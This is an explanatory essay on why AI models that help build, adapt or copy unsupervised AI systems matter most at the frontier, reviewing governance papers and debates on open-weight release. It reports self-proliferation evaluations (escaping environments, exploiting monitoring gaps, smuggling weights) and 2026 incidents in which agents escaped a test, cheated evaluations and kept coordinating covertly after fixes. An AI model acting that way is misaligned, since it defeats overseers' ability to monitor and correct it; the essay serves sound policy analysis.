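# Why proliferation-enabling capabilities matter most for the most capable AI models

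## What does it mean for an AI model to enable proliferation?

In writing on AI governance, proliferation means the spread of AI systems, and of the ability to make them, beyond the organisations that first had them. Most of this spread happens because people publish models, rebuild one another's work or, occasionally, steal it. But AI models now write software and assist with research, including research on AI, so a model may also help someone make or obtain another AI system. A model has a proliferation-enabling capability if it can help someone build, adapt or copy an AI system that then runs with nobody supervising it. Some people concerned with AI safety hold that this capability matters most in the most capable models, because only those models could help make unsupervised systems as capable as supervised ones.

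### Weights, training and release

The models discussed here are large neural networks, which are programs made of many connected units. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model does well on its examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then changes what the model does, or how well it does it, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems, and takes far less computing power.

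Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same account. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observe in *Frontier AI Regulation* that using a trained model is vastly cheaper than creating it, so many more people could misuse an advanced model than could make one. Someone who has the model's weights in effect has what the developer spent that money to create.

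A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. With this hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines or a partner company's, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Some hosted services also let customers post-train a model for their own purposes. With an open-weight release, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The press often calls such models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the training code or data.

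An AI model is also different from an AI system, which is one or more models together with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block some requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5.

### Controlled and uncontrolled systems

A developer that hosts its model can gate access to it, monitor its use and roll back a release, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. A controlled system is an AI system whose operator can, and does, monitor its use, enforce limits and withdraw it, while an uncontrolled system is one where no one exercises those powers.

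*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which, according to the paper, was downloaded over 3 million times a month from one site. If that model had shown the same kind of fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have recalled the copies. Users who have the weights can also switch off any filters that run alongside the model.

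The words "can, and does" in the definition mean that an operator must use its powers, as well as have them, for its system to count as controlled. A company that hosts a model but never looks at how customers use it, and enforces nothing, does not meet that requirement. If a firm downloads an open-weight model, offers it to customers through its own service and polices that service carefully, that system is controlled, even though the same weights run uncontrolled on thousands of other machines. The terms therefore describe running systems rather than sets of weights. Some cases fall in between, such as an operator that could withdraw its system tomorrow but monitors it badly.

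An AI system is "uncontrolled" when no one can monitor what the user does with it, limit that use or take the model back, even though the user can turn it off. A clinic that drafts medical notes with a downloaded model on its own computer, so that patients' data never leave the building, may be using an uncontrolled system. So may a linguist who adapts a model to a language that commercial developers have neglected, or a security team that wants to examine software without depending on an outside supplier. These are ordinary, lawful uses, and many are valuable because no developer oversees them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

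An uncontrolled system differs from what safety researchers call loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use that phrase only for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, including the user's, with no clear path to regaining it. Tse and colleagues leave such scenarios out of their framework because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open-weight release makes them worse than proprietary release does. Someone who accepts that judgement can still care about how capable uncontrolled systems become, because people can misuse a system that does exactly what they want.

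### Building, adapting and copying

A model might help someone obtain an uncontrolled system in three ways. These differ mainly in what the person starts with, and each has a precedent in which people did the work without much help from AI.

Building means training a new system from scratch. Suppose a small group has money for rented chips but nobody who has managed a large training run. A model could propose a design, write the training software and work out why a run keeps failing. OpenFold is a precedent for rebuilding an existing system. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020. Two years later, a diverse group of researchers had reproduced it and publicly released OpenFold, a similarly capable version. Anderljung and colleagues add that OpenFold needed much less data to train and was easier to run. However, AlphaFold is a specialised scientific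 tool. A general-purpose model is a much larger undertaking at today's prices, and a group with a model's advice would still have to pay for the chips.

Adapting means changing a system that already exists, usually by post-training an open-weight model. A model might help select training examples, write new ones, or test whether the changed version has improved. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by further training LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on sample answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. They soon took Alpaca offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for repeating the work stayed public.

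Adapting a model does not always make it more capable. Casper and colleagues report that people have post-trained thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. This makes a model more compliant but does not necessarily teach it anything. Only adaptations that raise ability are relevant to whether uncontrolled systems catch up with controlled ones.

Copying means getting hold of a system that someone else has built, or something close to it. The direct way is to obtain the weights. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for LLaMA's weights but did not publish them openly. Within a week, people had posted the files on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A model could assist with this kind of copying by helping an intruder find a weakness in the network where a developer stores its weights. The indirect way is distillation, which means training one model on the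 outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. This requires only the other model's answers, so nobody has to break in. Alpaca was therefore both an adaptation of Meta's model and a partial copy of OpenAI's, and real projects will often combine routes in this way.

Anderljung and colleagues warn that their historical cases are not necessarily typical and that some are benign. One case also shows that a system can be reproduced and still be controlled. DeepMind had a language model, Gopher, that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, apparently within about seven months of GPT-3's announcement. But DeepMind did not publish Gopher's weights, so the ability spread to another company but stayed under company control.

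Their paper also uses "proliferation" a little differently. Its "proliferation problem" is that a dangerous model may itself spread, through open release, reproduction or theft. A model with a proliferation-enabling capability can help a system spread, but that system may be a different one. Both meanings apply when a model that is good at this kind of help is published or stolen, because then the helper is uncontrolled as well.

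### AI development and self-proliferation

Most of the literature calls proliferation-enabling capability "AI development" or "machine-learning research and development", the name Google DeepMind uses in its safety framework. An early definition comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper recommends that developers test their models for nine dangerous capabilities. It focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics.

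One of the nine is AI development. They describe this as the capability of a model that could build new AI systems from scratch, including dangerous ones, or find ways to adapt existing models to do better at tasks relevant to extreme risks. It also covers a model that, as an assistant, could significantly raise the productivity of people building AI with both civil and harmful uses. Self-proliferation, a separate entry, covers a model that can break out of its computer environment and exploit gaps in the monitoring of its behaviour. Such a model could also earn money independently, spend it on cloud computing, operate many other AI systems, and devise ways to smuggle out its own code and weights.

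Building and adapting AI systems fall under AI development, but copying them is spread across several of the nine capabilities. A model that copies itself is self-proliferating, a person who uses a model to steal weights is drawing on its skill at cyber-offence, and a person who uses one to run a distillation project is drawing on AI development. The label "proliferation-enabling" is therefore slightly broader than AI development, because it includes self-proliferation and weight theft. It is also narrower, because it covers helping an outsider train an unsupervised system but not using the same skills to help a developer's own engineers train a supervised one. A test of AI development measures those skills but cannot show where the resulting systems will end up.

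The two entries also differ in who is in charge. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes tests of dangerous capabilities as attempts to find out what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases itself, to accomplish. A model that helps a person can do exactly what the person asks, and the danger lies in the request. The person also has things that software lacks, such as a bank account, a legal identity and perhaps a room full of chips.

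A model acting alone would have to acquire all of these, and it would also need some disposition to try. This is why the self-proliferation tests that Phuong describes in *Dangerous Capability Evals* include odd-looking exercises, such as building a product that people would pay for or editing a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for donations on the AI's behalf. She calls self-proliferation perhaps one of the less likely threats, but the breaking-out component has come up in practice. CSIS relays OpenAI's preliminary account of an incident in which its models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, moved across systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on an evaluation. Covering its own costs and sustaining further copies are different skills, and a model could have either without the other.

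Many cases fall between a model that helps a person and a model that acts alone. AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal with little oversight, can already do parts of a software project, and a person might give an agent a budget and a general instruction to improve a downloaded model. The person still chose the aim and supplied the means, so this counts as help, however little of the work the person does. The claim about the most capable models concerns help in this broad sense, and it does not depend on any model having the goal of spreading.

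### A capability whose product is another AI system

Most of the abilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list could be used directly to cause harm. If a model gives someone workable help with a biological weapon, the result is a weapon, and both the harm and the field of expertise are known from the start. Help with AI development instead produces another AI system, which will often cause no harm. Whether it does depends on what the system can do, who runs it and for what purpose.

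This makes the ability harder to police at the point of use. A request for help with a pathogen can look suspicious, but a request to fix a faulty training run looks the same whether it comes from a student, a start-up or someone building a tool for fraud. Anderljung and colleagues argue more generally that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context its developers cannot see, and that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses also hinder good ones. Even if an operator discovers an abusive customer and closes the account, any system the customer has already finished will keep running without the operator's filters or limits.

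A model that enables proliferation may also be more dangerous than its own skills suggest. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, other people or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. A model that is poor at some harmful task, or that reliably refuses it, might still help someone train a second model that does it well. How far the second model could surpass what outsiders already have depends on how capable the first model is relative to the frontier.

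Shevlane and colleagues loosely define a frontier model as one that is close to, or beyond, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that differs from other models in its scale, design or resulting mix of abilities. They concede that working out "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weigh them. They include the second condition because researchers understand novel models less well. Anderljung and colleagues instead define a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

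Neither version quite suits a claim about proliferation. A stolen copy of the world's best model would not count as novel, even though it is as capable as the original and is exactly the kind of model that a claim about proliferation should cover. And if frontier models were dangerous by definition, the claim that a certain ability is most dangerous at the frontier would be partly true by definition. It is cleaner to define a frontier model by capability alone, as a model at or near the highest general capability that any model has reached at a given date. A model can then stop being a frontier model without changing, once others overtake it.

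The capability gap is the difference in capability between the best controlled and the best uncontrolled system at a given date. The lag is the same gap measured in time, as the number of months by which uncontrolled systems reach a given level after controlled ones do.

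## Why would this ability matter most at the frontier?

Outsiders, meaning people who want an AI system that nobody supervises, can already download an open-weight model and use it to work on the next one. Another model therefore changes their position only if it gives them something their existing models do not. The argument for worrying most about frontier models rests on this point. No single source sets out the full argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from several.

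1. At a given date, the best controlled system is more capable than the best uncontrolled one.
2. This gap is worth keeping, chiefly because it gives people time to prepare for what uncontrolled systems will later be able to do.
3. A model with a proliferation-enabling capability can narrow the gap, whether outsiders copy that model or use its help to build or adapt another.
4. A model narrows the gap only so far as it is better than what outsiders already have.
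5. Frontier models are further ahead of what outsiders have than any other models are.

The same ability to enable proliferation therefore closes more of the gap when a frontier model has it than when a weaker model does.

The third premise has the most direct support in the literature. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the spread of an AI system is dangerous if the system could assist AI research and development (R&D), even if it is not directly useful for causing harm, because more people could then do frontier development and a coordinated pause would become harder. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which reports the conclusions of a two-day expert workshop, describes a thief who takes a developer's AI software and uses it to build stronger systems without hiring a research staff. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended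 particularly strong security for models that could significantly accelerate or automate AI development, citing the "uncontrolled proliferation" of such abilities as its reason.

However, these sources do not compare a strong helper with a weak one. That comparison depends on the fourth premise, that a model helps outsiders only to the extent that it is better than what they already have. Simple arithmetic shows how this works.

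### Copying a model

Let F be the capability of the best controlled system, U that of the best uncontrolled system, and c that of the model in question. If outsiders copy the model perfectly, U rises by

max(0, c − U)

which is the amount by which the model exceeds U, or nothing if it does not exceed it. When c equals F, copying closes the whole gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that a single index measures general capability, F is 165, U is 160, and both rise by 15 points a year. Outsiders need four months to gain five points, so that is their lag. Copying a model at 158 doesn't help them, because they already have something better. Copying one at 162 raises U by two points and cuts the lag to about ten weeks, while copying one at 165 eliminates the lag.

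This is the most that a copy can add, and it may add less. Distillation may capture only some of the original's ability, and outsiders with few chips may struggle to run a large model at all.

In the formula, c describes the model that outsiders end up with, which need not be the model that helped them get it. A weak model that was very good at breaking into networks could help someone steal the strongest model in the world, and U would rise by the full five points. The helper model makes a difference only if it is better at break-ins than the tools the thief already had.

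A single copy also closes the gap only for a while. If outsiders took the model at 165 and then made no further progress, the gap would grow by 1.25 points a month and return to five points after four months. To stay level, they would have to keep improving at the frontier's pace. Leaked systems can keep becoming more capable, as Clymer and colleagues point out, and skill at AI research helps with this. A stolen frontier model with that skill gives outsiders both a higher starting level and a better assistant for making further improvements.

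How far thieves would get with a stolen system is very uncertain. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold at which AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human assistance and little computing power. They call the mechanisms speculative and say that the threshold may never be crossed. Their definition of "little" computing power covers anything under a hundred times what frontier developers use for training, and that limit is far more than most thieves could ever obtain. So a system could meet the definition and still be of limited use to thieves.

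### Helping to build or adapt one

There is no equally simple formula for the value of help with building models. Outsiders can already ask the best uncontrolled model for advice, so a new model's marginal uplift is only the extra progress they would make with it. A model at 158 adds little if they already have one at 160, although it might be cheaper or more convenient. A model at 165 adds whatever five extra points are worth to someone trying to train a model, which could be a lot or very little.

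Suppose the boost raises outsiders' progress from 15 points a year to 20, while developers of controlled systems continue at 15. The gap then shrinks by five points a year, so a five-point gap closes in one year.

A steady 20 points a year is probably too high, however. If the help is valuable because the helper is ahead of U, it should lose value as U catches up. Suppose outsiders gain one extra point a year for every point by which the best controlled model exceeds their own. They still start by gaining 20 points a year, but the gap now decays exponentially, as 5e^(−t) with t in years. It falls to about 1.8 points after one year and 0.7 after two, but never quite closes. On this assumption, help with building brings uncontrolled systems close to the frontier but cannot take them past it. Outsiders would also need access to each new frontier model as it came out, because an older model would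 soon be no better than what they had built.

### The objection that both sides speed up

Developers of controlled systems can use the same models for their own research, and they usually have them first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. Anthropic also says that the share of its R&D work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If these developers are speeding up this much, the gap between controlled and uncontrolled systems may not narrow.

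The table starts from the same 165 and 160 and shows where each side stands after a year. The lag is the gap divided by the outsiders' own rate.

| Who speeds up | Developers' points per year | Outsiders' points per year | F after a year | U after a year | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 15 | 180 | 175 | 5 | 4 months |
| Outsiders only | 15 | 20 | 180 | 180 | 0 | None |
| Both equally | 20 | 20 | 185 | 180 | 5 | 3 months |
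| Developers only | 20 | 15 | 185 | 175 | 10 | 8 months |
| Both, developers more | 25 | 20 | 190 | 180 | 10 | 6 months |

If both sides speed up to 20 points a year, the gap stays at five points, but the lag falls to three months because outsiders cover those five points faster. So the objection is right that a model with this ability doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. If developers gain more from it than outsiders do, the gap widens.

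But developers speed up as soon as they have such a model, whether or not outsiders can use it. The effect of outsiders' access is therefore the difference between the case where both sides speed up and the case where only developers do. When only developers speed up, the gap grows to ten points and the lag to eight months. Giving outsiders the same help brings these back to five points and three months. Access thus narrows the gap by five points, exactly as much as when developers do not speed up at all. The objection shows that inventing the ability may not narrow the gap, but it doesn't show that the same is true of sharing it.

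The developers' extra speed also does not delay outsiders. Uncontrolled systems reach 180 after 12 months if they gain 20 points a year, and after 16 months if they gain 15. Someone who has to prepare for a particular ability at that level will care mostly about when uncontrolled systems get there.

It is hard to say whether frontier developers or outsiders would gain more in practice. Developers have the advantage in computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI systems matched human experts at AI R&D and cost about as much to run as today's, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. An outsider with the same model and a rented rack of chips could run only a tiny fraction of that number, and would have less computing power left for experiments. But Chan and colleagues also list diminishing returns among the things that slow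 research, because people make the easier discoveries first. This should slow frontier developers the most. Outsiders are partly repeating work that others have already done, and a model that can guide them through it could save them a lot of time.

Very fast progress could also leave outsiders much further behind in ability, even if they were no further behind in time. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if past returns to research effort held up and nothing else slowed progress. At 150 points a year, a four-month lag equals about 50 points instead of five, so outsiders would gain far more from a copied frontier model. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might rule out this scenario.

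### Why large investors get there first

The example so far has assumed that a gap exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the gap might last even though AI keeps getting cheaper to train.

Their model has three quantities: the money i that someone invests in computing power, the number of operations b that this money buys, and the performance p of the resulting AI model. Hardware prices determine how much computing power the money buys, so b = f_h(i). The quality of the training algorithms determines how much performance one gets from that computing power, so p = f_a(b). Putting these together gives

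p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_c is what they call compute efficiency. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

This has two consequences. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A given investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. This applies to everybody, including those who spend the most.

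The paper's example involves a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, who all want a "Capability X" that appears only above a certain level of performance. At first, nobody can reach it. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can, after a second the company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then, the large investor has reached a substantially higher level. The same falling costs therefore spread the capability and keep the large investor ahead.

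Dangerous capabilities should follow this pattern too. Most of them probably need high performance, so the largest investors will usually encounter them first and everyone else later. The same is presumably true of skill at AI research, in which case only a few companies will, for a time, have a model that can give outsiders help of a given quality. A small lead in performance may be enough, since abilities sometimes appear abruptly. On the index above, only controlled systems would have an ability that appears between 160 and 165.

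Pilz and colleagues initially make three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and people can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, the leaders have widened their lead by increasing their spending much faster than others and no longer publishing many of their algorithmic advances. If AI becomes good at R&D, the leaders might also have more and better automated researchers.

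Relaxing the last assumption has the opposite effect. If a leader publishes its weights, or somebody steals them, outsiders get the leader's performance without waiting for costs to fall. Pilz and colleagues' model also compares large investors with small ones, rather than controlled systems with uncontrolled ones, and the two comparisons match only while the large investors keep their weights to themselves. The model therefore supports the first premise, that the gap exists, only if those weights don't proliferate.

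### Whether the lead shrinks without any help

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will fade even if they go on outspending everyone. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text, and use an estimate of how loss falls with the computing power C that goes into training:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

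Extra computing power can reduce only the first term, and each tenfold increase removes less than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues compare someone who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year) and better algorithms (a further factor of 2.8). The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap has to shrink as both losses approach 1.7. With these figures, the lead peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was a state-of-the-art budget, or after about ten years on an older estimate of the scaling law.

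If this is right, uncontrolled systems will catch up anyway, and a model that helps them will only bring the date forward. But the result may not settle the matter, for several reasons. A small difference in loss might mean a large difference in what a model can do, particularly in long tasks or in competition. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leaders' advantage lasts longer when a task takes several steps that all have to go right. In their data on real models, the cheaper models have converged on the best ones at a fixed price per use, but at a fixed size the gap looks constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the result holds for models that learn from their own attempts rather than from a fixed body of text, and much recent training works this way.

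An outsider with a weaker model could also try to catch up by letting it work longer on each problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that this helps, by amounts that vary a lot between tests. But on every test except one of medical knowledge, newer models started to succeed with less computing power and improved faster as they got more, so a leader with the same budget would generally keep its lead. The exception is where gains level off for everyone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that extra computing power at the time of use brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Where returns diminish like this, a bigger budget for running models would not keep a leader ahead for long.

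### Specialised models

The formula treats capability as a single number, but outsiders specifically need a helper that is good at building AI. If a model were very good at this but mediocre in general, c would be below U and the formula would give zero, even though the model would still be useful to them. Pilz and colleagues noticed the general problem, pointing out that AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3 and that similar specialised tools might be dangerous without being expensive.

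There is now some evidence of this within AI research. Much of the cost of training and running a model depends on its GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip. In *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to write scripts that make kernels faster. On 116 new tasks, 91% of its attempts were correct, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About 78% were both correct and more than ten times as fast as a default version, compared with 37% for Opus 5. When the task was to improve an existing script, 59% of the small model's attempts at least doubled the speed, compared with 17% for the best general model.

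The comparison was not quite even. On the 116 tasks, the general models had to write complete programs, while the small model used a compact format that Tang and colleagues had designed for it. On the improvement tasks, every model had to use that format, but only the small model had been trained on it. The general models would probably do better with a more familiar interface. Still, the small model got none of the 116 tasks right before its specialised training, so the training clearly helped a great deal.

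Most of the content in the training examples came from an open-source compiler's search for fast kernels, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, wrote the explanations. An outsider could use the same tools without help from any controlled frontier model. They could also run the compiler's search directly, though it took about 39 times as long as the trained model and generally found slower kernels.

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) reports a similar result for a broader kind of work. A 3-billion-parameter model, trained with rewards for good scores on machine-learning competitions, got the best result on 8 of 12 tasks against much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. However, the tasks were chosen because the small model could already produce a valid first attempt at them, and the larger models are now old.

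These tasks are narrow, and building a competitive general model involves many others. *AutoLab* (2026), which tests models on long research and engineering tasks, gives a better idea of the whole job. One model scored far above all the others. The runner-up, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.50, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.46. As a research assistant, the leader therefore had much more to offer an outsider than the best open-weight model did, while the runner-up had only a little more, although both were closed models from leading companies. How much this ability matters depends on a model's lead at AI research, which its general capability predicts only roughly.

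*AutoLab* also found that open-weight models were notably weak at optimising GPU kernels, which is close to what Tang and colleagues' small model does well. This suggests that specialised models might matter most to outsiders by making up for specific weaknesses in their general models. A cheap specialist probably can't replace a frontier research assistant, but if it made up for one of these weaknesses, the frontier model's remaining advantage would be smaller than the index implies.

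### Several weaker models combined

The formula also applies to only one model at a time. If outsiders could combine several models into a system better than any of its members, a model below U might still raise U. Combinations of models that outsiders already have are less of a problem for the argument, since U is the capability of their best *system* and should already include them. But testing open-weight models individually may underestimate U.

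In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) combined five open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and tested them on 22 machine-learning competitions. In each round, all five models propose a change to the best program so far, and the highest-scoring version replaces that program if it is better. Each model also receives the others' recent failures. Measured by the error of the final program, the combination did 25% better than its average member and 17% better than a 70-billion-parameter model.

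The combination's advantage over its best single member was about 6%, however, and not statistically significant. It was also 7% worse than a single larger open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 122B. On a separate task, speeding up a kernel, the combination was the only one to make any progress when the models could see which check had failed. When they were told only that a kernel was wrong, Qwen 3.5 122B improved it by 31% and the combination by 11%.

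Other work on combining models has had mixed results. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) has models grade one another's answers and keeps the best. This method beat the strongest single model by about 5% on average across questions of fact, mathematics and following instructions. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), where models predicted how new ventures would fare, no larger group of models beat the best individual, and groups that included weaker models did progressively worse. One difference is how the answers were combined. The forecasting study averaged predictions, so a poor one made the result worse. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran every program and kept the one that scored highest, so a poor proposal wasted only the effort of producing and testing it.

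Much of AI research allows this kind of checking, because researchers can often measure whether a change to a model or its code has helped. Weaker models might therefore add more to AI research than to forecasting, but the effect so far is modest. Nananukul and Kejriwal's combination won medals in 4 of the 22 competitions, whereas the best systems built on frontier models have won medals in up to 80% of the same competitions, with 12 to 24 hours per attempt.

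## What is lost if uncontrolled systems catch up?

The argument's second premise is that the gap between controlled and uncontrolled systems is worth keeping. If uncontrolled systems could catch up without making anyone less safe, it would hardly matter which models helped them.

If dangerous abilities appear first in systems that somebody is watching, that lead gives people some warning and time to prepare before anyone has the same abilities in an uncontrolled system. Even after that, defenders may still have stronger systems than attackers.

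In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that open-weight models pose only a limited threat of AI takeover. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If developers learned to align their closed models, so that these reliably did what people intended, the aligned models would have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy before dangerous open-weight models caught up. Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage after that too. But he also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the condition for his argument does not yet hold.

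Alexander is more troubled by people misusing open-weight models, and he relies on governments reacting to small disasters. He argues that AI will make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an attack with even two victims would frighten governments into a ban. He accepts that AI might progress so fast, and such attacks might be so rare, that nobody attempts one between those two points.

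This reasoning holds only if uncontrolled systems improve gradually. Someone who stole a frontier model would skip the intermediate stages, including any at which a small attack might have alerted governments. A lead has some value against misuse as well, because it makes the danger increase more gradually.

### Whether anyone would act on the warning

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson spent a week at the Constellation research centre and asked several leading researchers why work on loss of control focused on models inside frontier laboratories. He reports in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) that most were much less worried about open-weight models. They expected closed models to stay far enough ahead that any loss of control would happen first inside a laboratory, giving the world time to deal with open-weight models. Dickson calls this position "Loss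 of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". He thinks most researchers hold some version of it, although his main evidence is a week of conversations at one centre.

His objections mostly concern what would happen after the warning. A laboratory might keep quiet about what it had seen. Anthropic's disclosure commitments were probably the strongest in the industry, but even they covered only deployed models, not those still in development.

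Researchers also had not agreed on a threshold for a serious control risk. Experiments had shown models scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own) and tampering with the rewards used to train them. Researchers disagreed about whether these results were worrying, and senior policymakers barely reacted.

Even if one laboratory raised the alarm, others might go on publishing weights, and a single capable open-weight model would be enough to create the risk. Governments might not stop them. Industry fiercely opposed SB-1047, a California bill whose provisions on open models Dickson considers modest. Effective rules would also have to apply worldwide.

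The events of 2026 offer some evidence about these objections. In July, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which fits the expectation that trouble will appear first inside frontier laboratories. OpenAI disclosed the incident within about a week, but it could hardly have kept it private because the victim was another company.

According to one timeline that CSIS cites, there had been an earlier sign some weeks before, when OpenAI's models began coordinating with one another to cheat on training tasks. The company found out when the coordination caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents were communicating again. OpenAI largely wasted the kind of warning that a lead is supposed to provide.

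Dickson's worry about continued publication has also proved justified. Alexander reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter in support of open-weight AI in July 2026. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

Dickson argues that a lag of less than a year is too short to negotiate and enforce global rules. He is probably right, but a short lag can still be useful. Suppose a defence takes D months to build after the first warning, and uncontrolled systems acquire the dangerous ability L months after that warning. People are then exposed for

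max(0, D − L)

months. With a lag of six months, a software fix that takes two months leaves no exposure, while a new vaccine factory that takes three years leaves 30 months. If the lag disappears, the exposure rises to two months and 36 months respectively. The slow defence loses the full six months of protection, even though it was never going to be ready in time.

Rules against publishing weights are different, because nobody can recall the copies. A rule adopted a month after a dangerous model is published does almost nothing about that model. For measures like this, a lead helps only if it is long enough to adopt them before such a model is published.

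### Stronger systems as defenders

In a reply to Dickson's post, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, control or align their models, even if others build misaligned AI without safeguards. The controlled models could defend against attacks by the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. This argument does not depend on stopping anyone from publishing weights.

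For this to work, defenders need an advantage that lasts after uncontrolled systems become dangerous. A lead in capability is one, and computing power is another. A commenter on the same post pointed out that weak actors with an open-weight model still have few chips to run it on, so a large developer would keep some advantage even if the capability gap closed. The commenter added that this advantage would not help much against an attacker who wanted only instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors, since that takes very little computing power.

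Dickson had a longer exchange about defence with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025), Dickson objected that the scenario almost entirely ignored open-weight models. If open-weight models were a year behind the leading ones, then by 2029 anyone could have a model as capable as one that had terrified its developers in 2028.

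Kokotajlo replied that a year's lag would make open-weight models irrelevant during such rapid progress, though he stressed that he was not confident. By the time a small laboratory published a dangerous model, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the armed forces. It would probably discover any terrorist group building a biological weapon. If it missed one, it would know how to stop the weapon or at least limit the damage.

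He also doubted that many groups want to build a "super virus" and lack only the knowledge. He wrote that he would become much more concerned if someone could show him ten such groups.

Dickson returned to the exchange in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026). He argued that Kokotajlo's defence requires military-backed surveillance of most users of open-weight models by about 2028. In his view, no country could impose this on the rest of the world alone, and few AI leaders would publicly support it. He also pointed out that models were already starting to offer some help with biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences did not exist.

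Much of this disagreement is about the speed of AI progress, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. The faster progress is, the larger the gap in ability that a year's lag represents. The defenders Kokotajlo describes are strong because he assumes very fast progress. Their lead would give them a great deal of protection, most of which would be lost if outsiders obtained a current frontier model. If progress is slower, as Dickson expects, the same lag provides much less protection, so less is lost when it disappears.

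### Using a model without improving it

Alexander writes in a footnote that he was one of several people who objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time, they expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, and then anyone with an open model could have become their own frontier laboratory. He finds the present situation less frightening because people with open weights "can use it but not improve upon it".

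If this is true, no single leak can eliminate the lead for long, because outsiders who copy the best model soon fall behind again.

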